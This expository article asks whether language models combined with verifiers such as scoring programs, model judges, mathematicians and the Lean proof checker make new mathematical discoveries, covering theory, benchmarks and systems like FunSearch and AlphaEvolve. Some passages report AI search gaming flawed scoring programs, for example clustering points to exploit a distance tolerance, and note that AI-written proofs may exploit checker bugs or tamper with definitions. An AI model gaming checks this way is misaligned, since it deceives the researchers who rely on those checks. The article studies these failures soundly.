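# Language models combined with external verifiers: can the combination make mathematical discoveries that no single model makes alone?

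## The question and the parts of a combined system

A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can write a mathematical proof, but it writes just as fluently when the proof is wrong. Researchers therefore often combine the model with a verifier, which is anything outside the model that judges its output. The verifier can be a program that checks each logical step, a program that scores a candidate object, a second model, or a mathematician. The two usually work in a generate-and-check loop, in which the model proposes something, the verifier responds, and the model uses the response to try again. The question is whether such a combined system discovers mathematics that the model would not discover alone.

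Until recently, the evidence suggested that combined systems could make discoveries that models alone could not, if only because so many of the successes came from combined systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, produced proofs that a computer could check. The same company's AlphaEvolve (2025) proposed constructions for a program to score. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in systems of this generation a program checked every candidate. Checking began to move later in the process in August 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and the computer-checkable versions came last. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*,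 the model usage needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found working with Claude and released in a form that a computer can check. A checker that runs after a discovery gives people a reason to believe it, but whether a checker helps to make the discovery is a separate question and harder to settle.

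Programs that propose and programs that check both predate language models, but most early ones did only one of these jobs. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, from 1976, generated short programs, treated them as mathematical concepts, and used hundreds of rules of thumb to choose which to extend. Lenat reported that it had rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, but it proved nothing, and he later conceded that any system generating enough short programs would produce some that an observer could read as sophisticated concepts. In the same year Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by reducing the problem to finitely many cases themselves and using a computer to check them. In 1996 William McCune's prover EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s, by exhaustive symbolic search. Machine learning later combined the two jobs, with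 neural networks learning from about 2016 to pick out useful lemmas for a proof checker and language models suggesting the next step in a proof by 2020. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a prover that solved high-school competition problems, two of them adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The proposer and the search

A language model is a function from finite sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to probability distributions over the next token. A program samples a token, appends it to the sequence, and calls the function again until the text is complete. This definition does not require the text to be true, and two runs on the same problem can produce different results.

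A model's harness is the software around it, which supplies tools, memory, a budget and a procedure. The model and its harness together make an agent. Part of the procedure is search, which decides which proposals to develop and which to drop. In the simplest kind, the system samples many answers and keeps the best. Rethlas, an open-source prover that Liu describes, works more like a mathematician. It keeps notes on failed paths and tries competing ways of splitting up the problem in parallel. If all of them fail, it looks for the obstruction they share before planning the next round. Any such procedure needs a signal about which branch is going well. A verifier could contribute to discovery by providing that signal, but a bad verifier does damage, because if it accepts a false lemma, all the work built on that lemma is wasted.

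### Four kinds of verifier

A scoring program takes the least computation to run, and it works when the answer is an object. One example is a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had one of order 668 until Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced one in August 2026. Finding it took decades, but a laptop can easily confirm it by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a generator–verifier gap in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, and point out that few problems have one. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement. A program can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists, and where it only compares decimals, a match is evidence and not proof. Someone also has to write the program for each problem, and may write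 it badly. In July 2026, one benchmark dropped two problems because their scoring programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

A second language model can read a proof in ordinary prose, in any field, with some more computation, but it sometimes accepts invalid proofs and rejects valid ones. Liu reports a test of what share of invalid proofs a verifier catches when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. The proofs were attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and the verifier was a deliberately weak model. With a single reading it caught none, because it could stay within the 5% limit only by passing everything. Voting among 16 readings caught 35.9%. A system called OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests each one, caught 58.0%. Stronger models should do better, but the ordering suggests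 that a single reading by a model is a poor check on a proof, and that organisation and extra computation improve it a good deal.

Mathematicians can judge more than other verifiers can, including whether an argument is new, whether its citations are accurate, and whether the result matters. They are also slow. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that the second round of First Proof took thirty referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and someone must repeat that work for every new system. Mathematicians can also make mistakes. OpenAI at first thought its model's attempt at one of the first-round problems was probably correct, then changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outsiders.

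The remaining part is the formal proof checker, which checks only whether each step follows from what came before, and does so far more dependably than a referee. It does not assess whether the theorem is interesting or the proof readable; the organisers of a Lean leaderboard for AI systems say they accept any correct proof, however unreadable. Most of the work in using a checker is translating the proof into a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

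### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof checker that most mathematicians and most AI developers now use. It is a programming language in which people write both statements and proofs. Here is a complete theorem, adapted in layout only from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*:

```
theorem t1 {p q : Prop} (hp : p) (hq : q) : p :=
  hp
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q, p follows from a proof of p named hp and a proof of q named hq. The second line is the proof, which is just hp. Lean treats a proposition as a type, roughly a kind of data, and a proof as an item of that type. To check the proof, Lean checks that the item on the second line has the type given as the conclusion on the first. It accepts hp, which has type p, but would reject hq, which has type q.

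The kernel makes the final check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The automation that fills in routine steps and the AI that wrote the proof can both have bugs, but the kernel should reject any result that is not a valid proof. Long proofs also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, by Hales's count. A proof can cite anything in Mathlib without proving it again. If an argument depends on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, the model has to formalize that result first, and it may fail to do so even when its mathematics is sound.

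Separating the statement from the proof lets a person accept a proof from a source they do not trust. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives a small example. A trusted person writes a challenge file with two parts left blank, each marked with the word "sorry". The first is a number called large, and the second is a proof that 37 is less than large. The solver fills in 38 and the two-word proof "by decide". A tool named Comparator then confirms that the theorem is still the one in the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. If the person wanted a prime above 37 but forgot to write that down, 38 would still pass. Checking the proof cannot reveal this kind of error, which is called a statement mismatch.

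The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise explains that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, which might exploit a bug or tamper with a definition, and recommends checking them with Comparator and several independently written kernels. The reader must still trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, that the kernels don't all share a bug, and that the person who wrote the challenge is trustworthy.

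### What "alone" can mean

To say that a model failed or succeeded alone can mean at least five things, each allowing more help than the one before:

1. One answer without tools. The model reads the problem, reasons, and writes a solution.

2. Many attempts without tools. More attempts give more chances to be right, but somebody or something has to pick out the right one, so a verifier enters at the end.

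3. A single agent with tools. One copy of the model works from one prompt and can run code or search the literature. If it tests its guesses by running code, it is already using a scoring program, and if it can call Lean it has a proof checker.

4. A team of agents. Danus, another of the systems Liu describes, has three to nine workers, a leader that assigns tasks and does no mathematics, and a referee that starts afresh with each claim.

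5. A model guided by an expert. The guidance may be a strategy for the proof or hardly anything: Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI got a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, by telling the model not to give up.

A single document can use the word in several of these senses. In Liu's tables, the column headed "Model alone" includes GPT-5.5 Pro in its web interface, which can search and run code. It also includes a setting called Ultra, which runs several subagents in parallel, and GPT-6 Astra after many rounds of expert guidance. Failures despite this much help are more telling, but they are not failures of a bare model.

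Developers can also use a verifier to train the model. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on a proof checker's verdicts, according to Adam Marblestone's account in Asterisk. A model trained this way may keep some of the benefit when it later runs without a checker.

### What counts as a discovery

The least demanding sense of discovery is deriving a known result again. This is easy to grade, but it shows little if the answer was in the model's training data. Ronnie Cheng, who had just finished a paper on matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), avoided this problem in May 2026 by holding the paper back while Liu and colleagues tried their systems on its main results. An apparently new result can also turn out to be known. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, which are questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, now collected on a public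 website. One of the problems it proved, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

A solution to a problem that really is open cannot have been copied whole, but it may not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts can need time to tell such a change from a new idea.

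Choosing a worthwhile question or inventing a useful concept is different work from solving a problem or verifying the solution. Liu divides research into six stages (discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application) and puts proposing conjectures in the first. Rethlas and related systems are intended only for problem solving and verification. Rethlas refuted a conjecture about a polynomial attached to every matroid and stopped there. The human authors then turned its construction into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture, which the agent had not connected to its own work. Lean could not have helped with that step, because its kernel needs a statement before it can check anything. Of the four verifiers, only the mathematician is well placed to judge whether a question was worth asking.

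### The comparison that would answer the question

For a given model and problem, let s(B, V) be the chance that the model solves the problem within budget B when it can consult verifier V, and s(B, 0) its chance without a verifier. The verifier's contribution to discovery is s(B, V) − s(B, 0). The budget has to include the resources used to run the verifier, because otherwise the combined system may do better only by using more resources. The same outside judge also has to grade both sets of answers afterward, or the comparison will confuse finding a proof with being able to certify it. The claim that the model could not make the discovery alone requires s(B, 0) to stay near zero however large B becomes, and an experiment can show this only for the budgets tested.

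Most of the published evidence is nothing like this. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed the usual faults: developers announce successes and not failures, they often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, they do not publish the human guidance, and it is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature. Their own benchmark corrects much of this by giving every model the same problems, the same harness, and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. But every model in it can use Lean, so the scores compare models with one another and cannot isolate what Lean contributes. Liu compares runs with and without a loop but does not match their budgets, and one of the runs with a loop lasted about five days.

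Any answer will also become outdated quickly. Liu expects that as models improve, they will stop needing the parts of a harness that make up for their weaknesses. Pharos, the September 2026 successor to Danus, has already dropped several components that Danus needed in July.

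## What theory predicts when a fallible proposer is paired with a verifier

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.001, then 1,000 attempts include a correct one about 63% of the time. Picking one of those attempts at random would still give a correct answer only 0.1% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. A perfect verifier would find a correct attempt whenever there was one, raising the chance of ending up with a correct answer to about 63% without changing the model.

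In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and counted a problem as covered if any answer was right. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, coverage for the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. When majority voting or a trained scoring model chose the answer, success rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. On problems stated in Lean, where the checker identifies the correct proofs, every gain in coverage was also a gain in success. The MATH coverage figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the answers are short and a model can hit on one by luck, which is very unlikely with a complete proof. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of the problems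 in one attempt, covered 57% in 10,000.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average success rate in it greatly overestimates how many problems repeated attempts will solve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on an average of 27% of attempts across 128 MATH problems. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's own rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Success rates across a set of open problems are likely to be at least as uneven, so success on the easier ones is a poor guide to whether extra attempts would solve the rest.

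### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

If the verifier makes mistakes, most of the proofs it accepts can be wrong. For example, a verifier might accept every correct proof but also 1% of the incorrect ones. If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.001, then 100,000 attempts produce, on average, 100 correct proofs and 99,900 incorrect ones. The verifier accepts all 100 correct proofs and about 999 incorrect ones, so only about 9% of the 1,099 accepted proofs are correct.

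In general, let τ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar proves that a system which makes N attempts and submits a random one of those accepted is right with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor on the right is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It does not depend on N, so more attempts cannot raise the success rate above a/s. In the example, the system reaches its ceiling of 9% with 1,000 attempts, while a perfect verifier would bring it to 63%.

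Rewriting the ceiling as odds shows why these errors do the most harm on the hardest problems. The odds that an accepted answer is right are p/(1 − p) × τ/f, so the verifier multiplies the model's own odds by a fixed factor, here 100. If the model is right one time in ten, 92% of accepted answers are correct. If it is right one time in a million, only 0.01% are. For accepted answers to be right more often than wrong, f has to be smaller than roughly p, so a verifier good enough for homework may be useless for open problems, where p is much smaller.

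Rejecting a correct answer does much less harm than accepting an incorrect one, because the proposer can try again. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that one language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM was stricter, accepting only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The two were tested on different data, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. At p = 0.001, the formula implies that about 0.25% of the answers accepted by the language model would be right, against about 3% for AceMath-7B-RM. A strict verifier helps only if the proposer can make further attempts. Iyengar found that, with a single attempt per task, filtering an agent's software fixes through a language-model verifier cut its success rate from 32.5%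 to 25.1%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already demonstrated the ceiling on programming tasks, using a short set of tests as the verifier and a longer set as the truth. Among programs that passed the short set, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The paper rightly treats proof checkers as the exception, because the ceiling disappears if f is zero, but more attempts still don't protect against a statement mismatch.

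Combining imperfect verifiers can make f small if their mistakes are independent. If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong proofs and err independently, both accept only one wrong proof in 10,000, and the share of accepted proofs that are right rises from 9% to 91%. But language models' mistakes are far from independent. By one estimate in *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes. In the data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised it for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. The same procedure helped on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where wrong acceptances fell by a quarter.

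The error rate f also changes as the model improves. Across 17 models on a programming benchmark, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and his co-authors found. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but its wrong programs are more plausible. The same is probably true of proofs, so an error rate measured on last year's model may be too low for this year's.

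### Checking a proof in parts

A verifier helps far more if it can check a proof before the proof is finished. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million tries (2^20 is 1,048,576). If a verifier confirms each step before the model moves on, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole proof takes about 40 of these single-step tries.

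*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a theorem. In it, a model writes D symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. On average, checking only finished strings takes 2^D × D calls to the model, or about 21 million for D = 20, while checking after every symbol takes 2D calls, or 40. The paper also constructs a task on which every method without a verifier for partial answers needs exponentially many calls.

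The theorem assumes a verifier that accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would complete it. Lean certifies only that each step is valid, and a proof can take endless valid steps without getting closer to its goal. For example, Lean would accept adding 1 to both sides of an equation any number of times. Suppose half the valid steps at each of the 20 stages were dead ends and nothing identified them. A chain of accepted steps would then complete the proof about once in a million tries, the same rate as at the start of the calculation.

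A search needs to estimate whether a partial proof is likely to succeed, as well as check that it is correct so far. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, show that the ideal rule picks each next step with a probability proportional to the product of three numbers: how likely the model is to propose the step, how likely the step is to be correct, and how well continuations from that point are expected to do. The third number is needed because a model that merely restates the problem scores well on correctness but makes no progress. To estimate it, they trained a network on partial solutions, each labelled with the fraction of ten sampled continuations that reached the known answer. Their problems were short and had known answers. An open problem may have no successful continuations to learn from, so the estimate would have to carry over from easier mathematics.

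*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains why this estimate is hard to get right. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, and small errors in a learned version can build up. In one of the paper's examples, the estimate is never off by more than a factor of 1 + ε, but the distribution of outputs drifts from the intended one by an amount that grows with ε times the square root of the output's length. With a 10% error, the two distributions could differ substantially within about a hundred steps.

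Their remedy is to let the search undo earlier steps. An estimate that comes one step too late to guide a choice can still show that the choice was bad. Their method moves forwards and backwards at random over a tree of partial answers, using the estimate to weight each move, and they prove that it stops a broad class of errors from growing with the length of the answer. They tested it only on small tasks, such as matching brackets and writing Python test cases, so its value for long proofs is still a prediction.

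### Finding an answer and checking one

All of this assumes that checking is easier than finding, which complexity theory makes precise. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check within the same kind of bound. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

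The knapsack problem shows why finding a solution seems harder than checking one. Given a list of whole numbers, the task is to choose some that add up to an exact target. Anyone can check a proposed choice by adding, but no known method finds a correct one quickly in every case. Botta and colleagues use this problem to show that producing an acceptable output can be NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly) even when checking outputs is easy and the model is trivially simple.

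A formal proof is a certificate that a computer can check. If P equalled NP and there were a practical algorithm for NP problems, finding proofs of reasonable length would be routine. But a proof that P differs from NP would not show that any particular theorem is hard to prove, because it would concern the worst cases in families of ever larger problems. Mathematicians find proofs without a fast method for every case, and a language model may do so too.

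A verifier that makes solutions easy to find may be too hard to build. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a verifier that accepts only the steps of a single correct solution. Anyone with such a verifier can generate the solution by trying each possible next step and keeping the one that passes, as long as there are not too many steps to try. Building the verifier is therefore about as hard as building the solver. Lean is easier to build partly because it gives much less guidance.

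Most open problems ask for a general proof rather than an object, so the proof itself has to serve as the certificate. Stating the claim in Lean makes this possible, but the proof could be any length, and no program can decide in general whether one exists. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof. They mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. If no proof exists, p is zero, and repeated rejections by the verifier don't show whether the problem is impossible or only hard.

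### Whether models need an outside verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that a language model cannot check its own answers. They proposed a loop, LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and outside programs criticise them. In their view, if checking an answer is easier than finding one, that helps a system that works the answer out. If a language model instead retrieves something resembling its training data, there is no reason to expect it to be better at checking than at finding, unless that data included plenty of corrections.

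Experiments at the time supported this view. Without an example to follow, GPT-4 produced correct plans for 210 of 600 block-stacking tasks, but for only 1 of 600 when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. In a graph-colouring experiment, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it passed over correct colourings it had already found. The combined system was therefore designed so that the outside programs guarantee that accepted plans are correct, while the model determines which plans the system can reach.

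Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review and revise their own answers without tools or outside information. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Accuracy could not fall in that setting because correct answers were never revised, so the result shows only the value of knowing when to stop. In another test, with nine responses per problem, copies of an older model scored 83.0% when they debated one another, while majority voting scored 88.2%.

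The claim about planning has not held up. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks to solve without tools, and used a validation program only to score the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. The tasks were not mathematical, and the model recognised some of the disguised puzzles, but retrieval alone is now a poor explanation of what such models do. The argument about guarantees still holds, because the validator was needed to separate valid plans from invalid ones.

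The evidence on self-correction has become mixed, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that accounts for much of the disagreement. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − A) × R − A × H.

For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, A was 17.4%, R was 35.0% and H was 19.1%, for a gain of 25.5 points. With the same R and H, a model that started at 90% would lose almost 14 points, and one that started at about 65% would break even. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in the earlier experiment and had little to gain. Llama's starting score is suspiciously low, though, since Meta reported over 80% for the same model on this test, and some of the gain may come from making up for a bad first prompt. Across the 28 models that Zhang tested on GSM8K,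 revision lowered accuracy for 10.

On research problems A is close to zero, so revision can do little harm and the outcome depends almost entirely on R. Training can probably raise R. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. Such training supplies roughly the corrections that Kambhampati and colleagues said were missing. For models already trained to reason at length, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra rounds of correction added little, perhaps because these models already check themselves while reasoning.

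There is still a case for a separate checker. *QED* (2026), which presents an open-source system for proving research-level results, reports that a leading model tended to accept its own flawed proofs, even when it checked them in a fresh session. In the earlier formula, f is high for exactly the errors the proposer tends to make. The checker may not need to be as strong as the proposer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition proofs, though up to 25% less consistent.

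### What selection cannot do

Even a perfect verifier cannot select an answer that the model never produces. If the model has probability p of producing a correct answer on each independent attempt, its chance of producing at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is zero for every k when p is zero. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. On this reasoning, a combined system could never discover anything that the model would not eventually write alone, although that might take longer than anyone could wait.

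The reasoning assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, but in a generate-and-check loop, later attempts depend on earlier ones. Let p_i be the chance that attempt i succeeds, given the failed attempts and the verifier's responses so far. The chance of success within k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k). A useful response can raise p_2 well above p_1, and a misleading one can lower it. The theory does not predict whether p_2 will rise or fall, or by how much.

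*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents a case where the verifier's responses helped. The theorem was that any number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote five independent proofs, and all five failed at the same step, a bound on the cube root. Lean reported where the proof failed and what remained to be shown. With that report, the model proved the bound by a different argument and finished the proof.

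Haiku solved 175 of 244 competition theorems with five unguided attempts at each, and 212 with VERITAS, which uses this kind of search. Another method spent more than twice as much on further drafts without showing the model any of Lean's output, and solved 177. The two methods also differed in other ways, and removing Lean's error messages from VERITAS lowered its total by just four or five theorems, so the messages explain only part of the gain. VERITAS also asks a language model which valid partial proofs look promising, because Lean cannot determine that.

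Even perfect feedback helps only if the model can use it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models revise short texts to meet exact requirements, such as a word count, while a program listed every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for the strongest. In failed runs, the model often returned to a draft that the program had already rejected. A Lean error message is less complete than those lists. It shows where a proof failed, but the model must work out whether the overall approach can still succeed.

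## Experiments with scoring programs: searching for constructions

An error message from Lean shows that an attempt failed, while a numerical score also shows which of two failed attempts came closer. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) use such scores to search for mathematical objects. A person writes a scoring program, a language model writes programs that build candidate objects, and the highest-scoring programs go into the model's next prompt. Experiments on these systems never remove the scoring program entirely. The closest they come to testing a model alone is sampling it many times and using the scores only at the end, to pick the best result.

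### A small search, step by step

Any two different rows of a Hadamard matrix agree in exactly half their places, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 0. In symbols, a Hadamard matrix H of order n satisfies H × Hᵀ = n × I, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. A matrix of order 4 has six pairs of rows, so a scoring program can count how many pairs give 0.

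In an invented run, the starting program fills the matrix with 1s and scores 0. The model rewrites it to put −1 in the last two places of every second row, and four pairs pass. The system stores this program, shows the model both versions with the better one last, and asks for another. The model now puts −1 on the diagonal:

```
-1  1  1  1
 1 -1  1  1
 1  1 -1  1
 1  1  1 -1
```

The first two rows give −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and the other five pairs also give 0, so the program scores 6 out of 6.

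The same rule fails at order 8, where every pair of rows has a dot product of 4 instead of 0. Scoring each program at several orders therefore favours more general rules. One such rule numbers the rows and columns from 0, writes the numbers in binary, and puts −1 wherever the row and column numbers have an odd number of 1s in the same positions. It works for every order that is a power of two, but not for 668.

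FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), runs this loop on a large scale. A person supplies a skeleton that builds the object piece by piece, and the model writes only the function that decides which piece to add next. Each prompt contains two earlier programs in order of score, followed by the heading of a third for the model to complete. The system runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid object. It keeps the surviving programs in separate groups called "islands". Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from one of the others, so that one mediocre idea doesn't dominate the search. The model does not change during a run. The published results took about a million samples, and the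 paper describes the model as a source of varied programs that makes little use of context about the problem.

AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch and gives them more context. Its prompts can include research papers and advice from the user. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system edits files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch wrote functions of 10 to 20 lines, and that it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In many of the mathematical problems, the models write and revise a program that itself searches for a better object. This program runs as ordinary computation, starting from the best object so far, with perhaps 1,000 seconds to improve it.

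### What the early systems found

FunSearch's main result concerned cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a largest possible cap set. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

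A related problem asks how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension n. If their size grows roughly like Cⁿ, the aim is to prove the highest possible lower bound on C. One FunSearch program raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it divided twelve coordinates into four groups of three and that rotating the coordinates within a group changed nothing. They then searched only for objects with this kind of symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total gain came after people read the program and changed the search. The best upper bound was 2.756, so the true value of C remained very uncertain.

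AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard numerical optimiser and made 15 changes to reach the version that found the new method. The scoring program rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number before checking the method, so the result is an exact identity. Novikov and colleagues report that, on more than 50 other problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

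*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including some for the finite-field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. It also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This was only part of the problem, because contestants also had to prove that no arrangement used fewer tiles.

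AlphaEvolve's failures are harder to interpret. When it searched for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, it returned only the objects that mathematicians already believed to be best. The conjectures may be true, or the search may have been too weak. It also struggled with problems from analytic number theory, even with expert hints. On other problems, it improved a bound only when it was given a better formulation or told about the right theorem.

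The search also exploited mistakes in the scoring programs. In one geometry problem, the program treated two distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of one another, so their distances counted as equal. Other programs checked only at selected points that a function was positive, and so could accept one that was negative in between. A random guess would rarely hit such a gap, but a search that keeps whatever scores highest is likely to find it. The false-acceptance rate f from the theory can therefore rise as the search goes on. Exact arithmetic, like the rounding in the matrix problem, closes some of these gaps.

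### Whether elaborate search earns its cost

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve did worse when every prompt started from the original program instead of an evolved one, when the prompt left out context about the problem, and when it used only a smaller model. FunSearch, by contrast, had gained nothing from larger models. Context also helped a successor, DeepEvolve. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports a best circle-packing score of 2.735 when the system relied on the model's own knowledge and 2.981 when it first searched the literature.

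An ablation compares a system with a version of itself that has a part removed, which may be a weak competitor. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first draws independent programs from the model and keeps the one with the best score. The second draws a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, regardless of score, and draws another batch. All three methods were tested on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, using Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with few hints, and a budget of $20 per problem.

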